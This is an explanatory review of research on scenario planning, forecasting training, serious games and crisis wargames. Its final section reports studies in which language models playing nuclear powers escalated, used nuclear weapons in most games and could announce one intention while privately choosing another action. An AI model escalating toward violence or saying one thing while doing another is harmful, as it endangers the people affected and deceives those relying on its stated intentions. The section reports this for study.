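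The analyst now puts the chance of a ban at 45 per cent, more than double the first estimate, despite learning nothing new about harvests or elections. The estimate for no ban has fallen only to 75 per cent, so the two figures add up to 120. Dividing both by 1.2 brings the total back to 100 but leaves the chance of a ban at 37.5 per cent, still well above the first estimate. If the facilitator had asked for eight stories, the figure would probably have been higher.

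Tetlock's explanation is that the stories are vivid and plausible, so "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". He calls experts who draw on many ideas foxes and those who rely on one big theory hedgehogs. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but in this exercise the foxes who specialised in the topic did worst. Hedgehogs were protected because they dismissed the odder scenarios. On this evidence, the open-minded specialists a foresight unit would normally want to hire are also the most likely to be misled by their own scenarios.

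Probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are a mistake whatever happened to Canada. The claim that the experts became less accurate is weaker, because it depends on how a few events turned out. Canada stayed together, but Quebec voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so a fairly high probability of a break-up may have been reasonable.

Officials who have never seen a disaster may start with too low an estimate of a catastrophic risk, like the students in Haifa who never drew the 32 points, so inflating that estimate with a few good stories could help. But the size of the increase depends on how many stories the facilitator asks for and how well people tell them, and neither has anything to do with the risk.

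Some researchers have the opposite worry, that scenario planners do not consider extreme enough outcomes. The standard method asks for the most extreme outcomes that are still "plausible". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested the effect of that word in a controlled experiment with 264 graduates recruited online. The participants studied diagrams of the forces affecting British house prices and deaths from Covid-19. They then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead, under instructions to make the values "probable", "plausible" or "surprising".

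| Instruction | Average gap between high and low house price |
|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 to £85,000 |
| Plausible | £83,000 to £100,000 |
| Surprising | £174,000 to £213,000 |

Each row gives two averages, one for participants who saw a simple diagram and one for those who saw a complex one. The type of diagram made no significant difference. For Covid-19 deaths, "surprising" again produced the widest ranges, and "plausible" and "probable" did not differ significantly. A workshop that asks for plausible extremes may therefore get little more than what people already expected. However, the participants were not experts, and the experiment measured how wide their ranges were without testing whether they were wide enough.

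These findings are compatible with Tetlock's, because an official can add an extreme outcome to the list of things a plan should survive without thinking it any more likely. Problems arise when people use the same session to add outcomes to the list and to estimate their probabilities.

Looking at several scenarios together can also distort the estimates people make within each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming a best or worst case had come true. Contrast effects appeared when people had also seen the opposite scenario, which should have made no difference. The specialists who filled in the food ministry's table might have been affected in the same way. The ministry could guard against this by having different people estimate each column.

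### The forecasting tournament

The best evidence about accuracy comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues led one of the competing teams and ran experiments within it. In the first year they randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to receive no training, scenario training or probability training. Some volunteers worked alone, some worked alone but could see other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams.

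Each training module took about 45 minutes. The scenario module taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against assigning competing outcomes probabilities that added up to more than one, as Tetlock's experts had done. The probability module taught people to start from a reference class, a group of similar past events, and check how often the outcome in question had occurred among them. It also covered averaging estimates and avoiding overconfidence.

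The volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before the start of 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and volunteers could update their forecasts. The table gives average Brier scores from the first year (lower scores are better).

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
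| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Overall, people given scenario training did better than untrained people, and people given probability training did better than both. The main test adjusted for question difficulty because people chose which questions to answer. Training also improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence. The gains from scenario training were small and seem to have come mostly in the first week of a question, when considering more possibilities probably helps most. By the last week, untrained people in teams did better than trained people working alone.

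The advantage of probability training over scenario training is uncertain. Among 384 people who each attempted more than 30 questions that year, scenario training improved scores by 11 per cent and probability training by 10 per cent. The team combined the two modules the following year, and throughout the four-year tournament trained forecasters kept a lead of 6 to 12 per cent over untrained forecasters. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and those who reported using a reference class tended to be more accurate. This correlation suggests, but does not prove, that much of the benefit came from using reference classes.

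The tournament tested a short lesson on thinking about scenarios rather than a day-long scenario exercise, which limits its use to someone planning one. Its results are still consistent with Tetlock's if the benefit depends on people learning not to assign too much probability to the new futures they imagine.

Training did not help forecasters with at least one surprise. In September 2011 they were asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 per cent, in line with how often such events had happened, and lowered the figure as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams scored an average of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Their reasoning may still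 have been good, since an event with a 20 per cent chance should happen one time in five. Anyone who judged a risk team by its forecast of a single catastrophe could likewise mistake good reasoning for bad.

### The dispute over experiments

Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues argue that experiments can establish what effect a part of scenario planning has, and that case studies can then show how that effect comes about in a real organisation. Many people who work in foresight doubt that experiments suit their field. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues trace this objection to the management scholar Henry Mintzberg, who argued in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organisations behave. They answer that doctors test a drug by itself, even though a patient may also need social support and the two together may do more than either would alone.

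Some researchers concede that no experiment on scenario planning has combined a random sample of real strategists with random assignment. A ministry that randomly assigned half of its planners to a workshop would struggle to stop them from discussing it with the other half.

Another obstacle is the number of participants that experiments need. Salo (2023), in *On the boundaries of experimental research on scenario planning*, imagines a researcher who wants to compare few scenarios with many, numbers with words, students with managers, and strangers with colleagues. These four comparisons make 16 combinations. With five people in each group, observing each combination once would take 80 people, and observing each 20 times would take 1,600. Nobody could take part twice, because the first round would affect the second. Salo still favours more experiments, but expects them to reveal general patterns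 rather than what will happen in a particular workshop.

The argument became heated over Schoemaker's 1993 study, which suggested that scenarios widen people's ranges through the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems likelier than the bare event it contains. For example, a flood caused by a failing dam cannot be likelier than a flood from any cause. Derbyshire's group ran a similar experiment, did not get Schoemaker's result, and said that Phadnis and colleagues had not reproduced it either. Schoemaker objected that they had misrepresented the Phadnis study and ignored Kuhn and Sniezek. In their reply, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) rejected the first charge because they had said that the Phadnis workshops used a different scenario process. They accepted that they had left out Kuhn and Sniezek, but said their separate paper on the experiment covers that study. They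 argued that the question should be judged on the accumulated evidence. When other critics warned that experiments could divide the field, the group answered that the field might benefit from more disagreement.

Mintzberg's objection is much stronger against some claims than others. A 20-minute experiment can show that people give wider ranges when they read "surprising" than when they read "plausible", but not that a ministry would handle a famine better after ten years of scenario workshops.

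The evidence that scenario planning helps whole organisations is mostly correlational. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits. The planning may have helped, but it could also be a result of the higher profits, since profitable companies can more easily afford planners.

### What to combine for rare events

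Nobody has tested whether scenario exercises make people better at estimating catastrophic risks, and nobody will soon, because such events are too rare to check the estimates against. Experiments on more ordinary questions favour having officials first estimate probabilities from past frequencies, then use scenarios mainly to test plans.

To estimate the risk of a volcanic winter, each official would first work alone to find a reference class. If the records showed two comparable eruptions in 400 years, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent a year, or 14 per cent over 30 years. Two events are too few for a precise estimate, but they give everyone the same starting point. The officials would then compare their reasoning as a team. They would work through scenarios only after that, using several contrasting ones, at least one starting from a surprising outcome, to see which plans held up.

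At the end of the day's exercise, staff would estimate the probability of each outcome again and check that the total was 100 per cent. Anyone who had raised an estimate from 14 to 30 per cent would have to say what evidence justified the change. They could cite an eruption that the records had missed, but not the fact that they had spent the afternoon imagining one.

Advanced AI and engineered pandemics have no comparable record, and officials will disagree about which past events resemble them. A wide probability range, such as 1 to 20 per cent, would be more honest, and officials could look for options that make sense at both ends of it. They can also practise on related questions that will have answers within months, such as whether a particular country will restrict exports of medical supplies by June. They would learn how well calibrated they are on those questions, but nobody knows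 how far skill at three-month forecasts carries over to thirty-year ones.

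## Do serious games teach better than briefings and lectures?

A day-long exercise takes twelve officials away from their desks, while a lecturer could give them the same facts in an hour. To justify the extra time, an organiser needs to show that players learn more than people taught by briefing or lecture. Whether they do depends on what they are supposed to learn. After the eruption exercise, an official might say that the day was fun, worry more about volcanoes, remember that the law allows compulsory slaughter only to control disease, or be better at making decisions on incomplete evidence. Researchers measure all of these (enjoyment, concern, knowledge and skill), and a game can improve one without affecting the others.

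### What reviews of learning games found

Most of the evidence comes from computer games played by students. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (Sitzmann, 2011) pooled 65 studies with 6,476 trainees. Trainees who used simulation games outscored comparison groups by 11 per cent on factual knowledge, 14 per cent on practical knowledge and 9 per cent on later tests of memory. The largest difference, 20 per cent, was in their confidence that they could do the task. These percentages appear to be gains in percentile, like the 25 per cent for debriefs, so the average player would outscore about 61 per cent of the comparison group on factual knowledge. Sitzmann also found strong evidence of publication bias, and players learned less than comparison groups that were also taught actively.

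*A Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive and Motivational Effects of Serious Games* (Wouters, van Nimwegen and colleagues, 2013) compared computer games with conventional teaching such as lectures, reading and drills. It used 77 comparisons covering 5,547 people. Players scored an average of 0.29 standard deviations higher on tests of knowledge and thinking skills, and 0.36 higher on delayed tests, most of which were given one to five weeks later. The games were not significantly more motivating than conventional teaching, which is surprising because people often choose games for that reason.

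Suppose 30 staff average 60 on a test after a lecture on emergency powers, with a standard deviation of 10. Another 30 who learned from a game with an effect of 0.3 would average 63. If the pass mark were 60, about 15 people would pass after the lecture and 18 or 19 after the game. This gain is worthwhile if the game takes as long as the lecture, but harder to defend if the game takes all day.

The average also hides large differences between studies:

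| Type of study | Average advantage of games (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| One session | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Several sessions | 0.54 |
| Game as the only teaching | 0.20 |
| Game combined with other teaching | 0.41 |
| People played individually | 0.22 |
| People played in groups, mostly pairs | 0.66 |
| Random assignment | 0.08 (not significant) |
| No random assignment | 0.44 |

Sitzmann, quoted in Games and Learning, likewise wrote that trainees learned most when they could play as often as they liked and when the game was part of a wider programme. Wouters and colleagues suggest that people who play alone pick up an intuitive feel for a problem without putting it into words. Explaining a move to a partner or taking part in a debrief would help them do so.

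When researchers randomly assigned people to play or not, games had almost no advantage, so some of the benefit in the other studies may have come from keener teachers or better students. However, the randomised studies may also have given people less time to play, because random assignment is easier for a single laboratory session than for a whole term.

For a manager choosing between a game and a lecture, the most relevant result is that games had an advantage of only 0.06 over passive teaching (lectures, slides and reading), which is indistinguishable from zero. Almost all the studies in that comparison used a single session, as most exercises for officials do. Only two of the 77 comparisons involved adults over 25, and none of the games had a human facilitator running a crisis around a table, so the results may not carry over to tabletop exercises. Games with simple, schematic graphics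 did better than photorealistic ones, which is good news for organisers with small budgets.

Later reviews have not made the case for games much stronger. *Efficacy of Serious Games in Healthcare Professions Education* (2021) pooled 29 randomised trials and found no clear advantage over other teaching in knowledge, skills or behaviour. Players became slightly more confident in their skills, which is worrying if their skills have not improved. *A Meta-analysis of Learning Outcomes in Serious Games and Narrative Synthesis* reports a much larger effect, 0.64, from nine studies, but that figure compares players' scores before and after a game, and a lecture would raise scores too. *Does gamification improve university learning?* concludes that the effect of gamification varies with the setting, the design of the teaching and the researchers' methods.

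Broader research on simulations is more encouraging. *Simulation-Based Learning in Higher Education* pooled 145 studies of students practising complex skills and found a large average benefit (an effect size of 0.85). Learners with more prior knowledge gained more from periods of reflection, which gives organisers another reason to keep time for the debrief when the players are experienced officials.

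### The Sirius programme

IARPA, the agency behind the forecasting tournament, also ran a programme called Sirius to test whether video games could make people less prone to common errors of judgement. According to *Iterative Design of Serious Games* (2021), the first of its two phases covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the bias blind spot (noticing bias in others but not in oneself) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character when their situation is the cause). The second covered anchoring (giving too much weight to one piece of information), judging how likely something is by how typical it seems, and projection (assuming others think and feel as we do).

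In the first game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a missing neighbour, judging people and testing theories on limited evidence. After each of the three levels, experts explain the biases, and the player sees how biased their own choices were and does practice problems. One example used in the teaching is intelligence analysts' mistaken conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

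In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues compared each game with an IARPA training video about the same biases. They randomly assigned paid volunteers in Pittsburgh to play the game once or watch the video once. The volunteers took a test of biased judgement before the training, immediately afterwards, and 8 or 12 weeks later. In each experiment about 240 people finished the laboratory session, and about four-fifths of them took the later test. The table shows how far their bias scores fell.

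| | Game, immediately | Game, later | Video, immediately | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three biases (8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Second three biases (12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

The first game was clearly better than its video. After 12 weeks, the second game's lead over its video was small enough to be due to chance, and the game was still significantly better only for projection bias. For anchoring, the game and the video were equally effective throughout.

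The volunteers also took a test on recognising the biases and telling them apart, and at first the video improved their scores more. In the first experiment, people who watched it improved from 35 to 69 points out of 100, while those who played the game improved from 36 to 59. By the later test, this difference had disappeared. A trainer who gave only a knowledge quiz at the end of the day would therefore have chosen the video, even though the game did more to improve people's own judgements.

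The skill also carried over to problems the game had not covered. Morewedge and colleagues tested six forms of confirmation bias. The first game taught three of them, and players also improved on the other three.

The game took about an hour and the video half an hour, so some of the game's advantage may have come from the extra time. There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement in both groups could have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. Some of the researchers had also helped make the games, though outside analysts checked their results. Even months later, players had improved on their own first scores by more than one standard deviation, a much larger effect than in other research. Across 41 randomised studies of debiasing lessons in education, the average benefit over a control group was 0.26 standard deviations.

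The experiment closest to an office briefing compared a game with a slideshow. According to *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation Through a Digital Game*, both reduced bias immediately, but the effects had weakened four weeks later. People who saw the slideshow and then played the game did best at both points. This supports giving staff a briefing and then a game, as the larger reviews also suggest.

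### Does the training carry over to other decisions?

People who expect a test on bias can be careful just while they take it. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training carried over to a decision that people did not connect with it. Graduate students at the business school HEC Paris signed up to play the Terry Hughes game, which the school advertised as a way to improve their managerial decisions. They also had to solve an unannounced business case in one of their ordinary courses, which had different teachers. Some had played the game by then and others had not.

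In the case, the student leads a motor racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. The potential winnings favour racing, but the engine has failed before. One chart shows the temperatures at which it failed, with no clear pattern. Another chart, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. The student can see that the engine is almost certain to fail in this cold only by comparing the two. Someone who wants to race and looks only for evidence in favour of it will probably stop at the first chart. The case imitates the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

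Of the 182 trained students, 58.8 per cent still chose to race, compared with 72.2 per cent of the 108 untrained students. Early copies of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* describe this as a 29 per cent reduction, and that figure still circulates. The current abstract gives 19 per cent, which matches the two shares (13.4 ÷ 72.2). Training seven or eight students would lead to about one more good decision not to race.

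In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, but not significantly more arguments against it. The training seems to have helped by making them less eager to build a case for what they wanted to do, though they may have decided first and written the arguments afterwards.

The main weakness is that students chose their own training dates, so the trained group may have been better at such problems from the start. That group scored slightly higher on a short test of careful thinking, although the game could have caused that. Sellier and colleagues found that the effect remained when they adjusted for grades and test scores. It also remained among the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case. Of these, 48 per cent of the trained students and 73 per cent of the untrained chose to race. These checks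 make self-selection a less likely explanation but, unlike random assignment, they can't rule it out.

Very few other studies have tested for transfer. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 suitable studies of whether debiasing training lasts or transfers, and only one of them tested transfer. Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti caution in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* that their result comes from a single field experiment and that others need to repeat it elsewhere. The racing case also contained all the information needed for a right answer, which people making decisions about catastrophic risks usually lack.

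### Climate and outbreak games for people close to policy

Games for policy audiences usually have other aims, such as making a distant danger feel real. One role-play was about climate tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly. Players represented governments in climate negotiations from 2018 to 2043, and a computer model calculated the results of their spending every five years. They then wrote stories about people living in 2118. Between May 2018 and December 2019, 84 people played it in seven workshops, mostly at United Nations climate talks and scientific conferences. The designers wanted negotiators to play, but only 8 per cent of the players were diplomats. The 42 people who completed surveys before and after the game were mainly scientists.

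These players were already worried before the game, when 95 per cent rated tipping points as very serious. Their average concern rose from 4.46 to 4.62 on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but they had little room to score higher. In the debriefs, many players said that they were now much more concerned and that writing the stories had made the danger feel personal. Either the survey missed a real change or the players who spoke up were the ones the game had affected.

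The game more clearly changed what players believed about particular tipping points. The share who thought it virtually certain that coral reefs had reached theirs rose from 13 to 53 per cent. The organisers wanted this change, but they had also made the point about reefs in a presentation before play, so a briefing alone might have done as much. Players came to think that the loss of Arctic summer sea ice was less likely, probably because it happened in fewer than half of the workshops. They also came to see a shift in the northern forests as further away, and it never happened in the game. The designers had not intended either change. Players seem to have treated events in the game as evidence about the real climate, which is a risk of teaching with a fictional scenario.

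World Climate, a role-play of the same negotiations, has reached a much wider audience. In 2018 Juliette Rooney-Varga and colleagues reported on surveys of more than 2,000 participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Knowledge of climate change, feelings of urgency and hope, and the wish to learn and do more all increased. The gains were just as strong among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets, so the game did not only work on people who already agreed with its message. Participants who gained a sense of urgency also tended to become more willing to act, but gains in knowledge had no such link. Without a comparison group who heard a lecture, we can't tell how much the role-play added. Willingness to act, measured minutes after a game, may also fade.

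Some games teach ideas that people find hard to grasp from a slide. Parker, Cornforth and colleagues (2016), in *Using a Game to Engage Stakeholders in Extreme Event Attribution Science*, describe CAULDRON, a game they designed for climate policymakers. Players act as farmers and roll a die each year to see whether there is a drought, which at first has a one in six chance. The organisers then announce that the climate has changed and hand out new dice, some of which double the chance of drought. Players have to work out from their own harvests whether their risk has risen, and then negotiate over who should pay for the losses.

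The game shows why it is hard to learn from rare events. Over five years, a country whose risk has doubled has a 46 per cent chance of seeing no more than one drought, and a country whose risk has not changed has a 20 per cent chance of seeing two or more. Many players will therefore reach the wrong conclusion through no fault of their own, and they find this out when they open the containers and look at the dice. The game seems well suited to teaching this, but Parker and colleagues judged it by watching players, many of them climate scientists and students, and collecting their comments. Their evidence therefore shows how people received the game, not what policymakers learned.

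The Canadian outbreak game did reach government staff, with 15 of its 18 players from the foreign and defence ministries, but its survey recorded opinions rather than knowledge or skill. Smith and colleagues report that five of the 12 people who named their biggest lesson mentioned cooperation. One wrote that teams became competitive too quickly when they could not see how their interests matched. A lecturer could have told them this briefly, but officials may be better at avoiding the problem after causing it themselves. Nobody has tested whether they are.

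### Future Design

A game can also change decisions by changing whose interests the players represent. In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues developed Future Design, in which some participants speak for people who will live decades from now.

Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Negotiating with the Future* (2017). Groups of three chose between taking more money, which reduced what the next group could earn, and taking less, which did not. In Saijo's illustration, the first group can take $36 or $27, and each time a group takes the larger sum, both amounts fall by $9 for the next group. Four groups that always took the larger sum would get $90 in total ($36, $27, $18 and $9), compared with $108 if each took $27. In the experiment, 28 per cent of ordinary groups took the smaller sum, compared with 60 per cent of groups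 in which one member had the task of representing future generations.

This is a large difference, but the person in the role may not have persuaded anyone. Suppose each of the three members privately favours the sustainable option with a probability of 35 per cent and the majority decides. About 28 per cent of groups would then choose it. If one member always votes for it, only one of the other two has to agree, and the share rises to about 58 per cent without anybody changing their mind. This comparison is rough because the real groups talked before deciding, but it suggests that the role may work mainly by guaranteeing one vote for the sustainable option. The experiment measured choices about small sums of money within a game. It did not measure concern, knowledge or lasting skill.

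The town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried the approach on real plans. In workshops that began in 2015, some groups of residents discussed the town's future as themselves, while others imagined living there in 2060. The groups then negotiated a shared plan. Keishiro Hara, Saijo and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than half of the agreed measures had come from the 2060 groups. The mayor declared Yahaba a "Future Design town" in 2018, and the town set up an office for future strategy the next year. This shows that the town adopted the method, but not whether its later decisions were better for the people of 2060.

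The role would be easy to add to an exercise for officials. In the eruption exercise, for instance, one member of each team could speak for the people who will have to rebuild the country's herds ten years later. The laboratory result suggests letting that person vote as well as speak.

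## Do players behave as real decision-makers would?

In the eruption exercise, three foreign ministry officials play the neighbouring country that exports grain. If they withhold grain much longer than the real government would, the agriculture ministry's team may conclude that the neighbour won't bargain, and may not try in a real shortage. Unrealistic behaviour does less harm when the lesson is about the players' own institution, such as the gap in the law on slaughtering livestock.

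### Levine against Schelling

In 1964 Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about crisis games in drafts that circulated in RAND's internal mail. Levine thought the issues were still relevant in 1991 and republished the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991), according to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (A Horse of Peas, 2007).

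Levine objected that games combine "ersatz history" (invented events far from present ones) with "ersatz people" (players who lack the characteristics of the leaders they represent). He thought the resulting biases made games a poor source even of hypotheses. According to A Horse of Peas, he also feared that players would come to see the one scenario they had played as probable, and that readers would treat a game's result as evidence if its wording allowed them to.

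Schelling replied that a game has at least two groups deciding separately, neither of which knows what the other is planning. One side can then bluff, or offer a concession that the other takes for a threat. A single team working together cannot produce such misunderstandings. In a 1987 essay, quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2020), he added an "impossibility theorem" that nobody, however imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Games also show how obvious something is to people who don't already know it. Someone who has hidden a face in a drawing has to show it to somebody else to learn how hard the face is to find. Likewise, the organisers of the eruption exercise know that the exporter's "inspection" is really an export ban, so they need players to find out whether officials would notice.

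Jones defended the invented history. He suggested starting from current newspapers and adding only future equipment, because disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus last for years. This was good advice for Cold War crises, but it is less helpful for a volcanic winter, which has no long-running dispute to build on.

Schelling's theorem is true, but it is an argument for involving other people, whether or not they play a game, because a colleague who reads a draft plan can also think of things its writer missed. His point about misunderstanding is a stronger argument for games, because a reviewer who has the whole plan will not misread it as an enemy would. Neither point shows that an idea from a game is likely to come true, which was Levine's main concern. Later evidence supports that concern. Tetlock's experts raised their probability estimates after imagining scenarios,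 and George Ball wrote as if a game had settled whether bombing North Vietnam would work. Researchers have since tested whether "ersatz people" make unrealistic decisions.

### Role-play as a forecast

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, compared ways of forecasting decisions using real conflicts whose outcomes were known, such as a pay dispute between nurses and their employers. Some participants read about each conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. Others acted out the parties' roles, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), 21 game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, made 99 forecasts about six conflicts.

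*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) extended the comparison to eight conflicts. The game theorists got 31 per cent of 102 forecasts right, and students using their own judgement got 32 per cent of 357 right. When people acted out the conflict, 62 per cent of 105 forecasts were right. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds a cheaper method, in which forecasters list similar past conflicts and use their outcomes. Forecasts made this way were right 45 per cent of the time.

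Imagining the other side's point of view does not seem to be enough. Green, in *Role Thinking*, asked 27 naval postgraduate students and a larger group of less experienced students to do this for nine conflicts. Their predictions were right about a third of the time, hardly better than guessing. This supports Schelling, because the gain came from interaction rather than harder thinking. University students also reproduced most of the decisions that managers and union leaders had made, which counts against Levine's view of "ersatz people".

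The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, argued that the biases in Green's first study favoured game theory, so the true advantage of role-play was probably larger. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, since he had long recommended role-play and his own review had found it right in 56 per cent of 143 predictions, compared with 16 per cent of 172 for unaided experts. Someone who knew the outcomes also had to write the role descriptions and the lists of decisions, and could have left hints unintentionally. The 105 role-plays covered only eight conflicts, so they provide much less evidence than single role-plays of 105 different conflicts would.

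Armstrong's review found that role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. The grain negotiation fits this description fairly well, unlike an AI emergency involving six governments and several companies. Even in Green's conflicts, 38 per cent of the role-plays ended differently from the real dispute, so an official who watches just one has a good chance of learning the wrong outcome.

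### Players with nuclear weapons

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so researchers cannot compare nuclear games with real events, as Green did with his. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) studied the declassified records of Cold War games that included senior American officials. Players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, partly because they feared retaliation. Some also worried about their reputations or thought that conventional weapons would work better.

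The players' restraint is consistent with history. Ludvik (2019) notes in *Article Review 120*, a review of Pauly's article, that the historical answer to Pauly's question has been "an almost unqualified no". But few real leaders have faced situations as desperate as those in the games, and the surviving game records may not be typical. A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, repeats a warning that declassification can bias what researchers infer from old games. Restraint was also not universal, as the players in Proud Prophet ended with a general nuclear attack.

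Players' behaviour can also depend on the kind of game. In the early 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists each developed their own Cold War games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. It attributes the difference to the realism of the social scientists' games and the emotion they aroused. However, the two groups differed in their players as well as their rules, so the cause cannot be determined from this history alone.

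Experiments can show how one feature of a game affects players' choices by changing that feature and keeping the rest the same. The International Crisis War Game varied whether players had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system and whether their own system was vulnerable. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* reports the results from 580 players. Fear of being hacked gave players no immediate reason to strike first. The greater danger came from players who trusted their own hacking tool and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces.

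This design partly answers the objection that nothing is at stake in a game. If players attack 20 percentage points more often than real leaders would in every version, the difference between versions can still be accurate. A trainer could therefore tell staff that overconfidence in a cyber weapon is dangerous, but should not tell them how often real leaders would attack.

SIGNAL is an online game from American universities and national laboratories. Three players govern neighbouring countries, two of which have nuclear weapons, and the researchers can vary the arsenals. Online play can produce far more data than a series of workshops, but the game's designers found it hard to build up a population of players, and most volunteers will never advise a president.

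Researchers who want experienced players have to accept smaller samples. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games played in early 2023 by people with at least ten years in national security. The researchers randomly varied how much players knew about a rival's military use of AI. The benefit of using such experienced players is not obvious. In Green's thesis, expertise made no apparent difference to forecasters' accuracy, although experts had expected it to. The best check would be to give officials and students the same game and see whether a change in the scenario shifts both groups' behavior in the same direction.

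Senior officials also draw on the last crisis when they play. In the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play*, Jacquelyn Schneider says that players in the 1964 Vietnam games often referred to lessons from the Cuban missile crisis. This made their play more realistic, whether or not the comparison with Cuba was a good one, since they would presumably have reasoned the same way in office.

### Common distortions and how to limit them

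A player who orders a slaughter of livestock faces no real consequences. The organisers could have players write and read aloud the speech in which the minister announces the slaughter to farmers. This restores some of the concern for reputation that Pauly found in the nuclear games.

People who set aside a day for a crisis exercise expect a crisis and want to act. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, observe that games give players a strong bias toward action. Organisers should treat waiting as a move with its own benefits and drawbacks. If they run eight sessions a year, they could make one or two of them false alarms without telling players which.

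*Getting The Most Out Of Your Wargame* advises designers to work closely with the sponsor to understand what the sponsor hopes to learn. Designers may also find out which results the sponsor wants, and shape the game to please them. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), written by a working group of practitioners, held that a valid game required honest and complete reporting. Before play, the sponsor could write down which results would count against the current plan. Somebody from another office should write the report and include any rulings that the organisers reversed, as happened in the Midway and Millennium Challenge games.

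To keep senior players from dominating the discussion, each player can write down a decision before it starts, and the most senior player can speak last. A stand-in can also speak for a very senior player, as in Proud Prophet.

Players often make an opponent more reckless or single-minded than a real government would be. Giving the opposing team its own aims, voters and shortages can make its behaviour more realistic. According to War on the Rocks, the team playing the communist side in a 1962 game on Vietnam said that its objective was "to win even though it might take years", while the American team seemed to want only not to lose. The communist team was a believable opponent with a reason to be patient. Organisers can also ask a second group to play the same country. If the two groups behave very differently, trainers should not present either group's choices as the way that country behaves.

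### Language models as players

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now play any role in a game. The first comparisons, from 2024, used models that are long out of date. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises two of them. Rivera and colleagues found that models escalated unpredictably in wargames between invented nations, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

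In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none withdrew or made a concession. GPT-5.2 played passively and lost every game without a deadline, but with a deadline it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons and won 75 per cent of its games.

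League and Dawson got a different result. In their game, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute twice found a way out of the crisis, even after one received new tactical weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the objective, rather than a general tendency of the models, may cause the escalation. However, League and Dawson ran the game only a few times, and it also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They say they don't know which difference mattered.

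Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the models' aggressive reasoning to their training texts. Public writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies. People express doubts more often in private, which leaves fewer texts for a model to learn from. This explanation is plausible, and it does not rule out League and Dawson's, since an instruction to win might bring out the aggressive reasoning.

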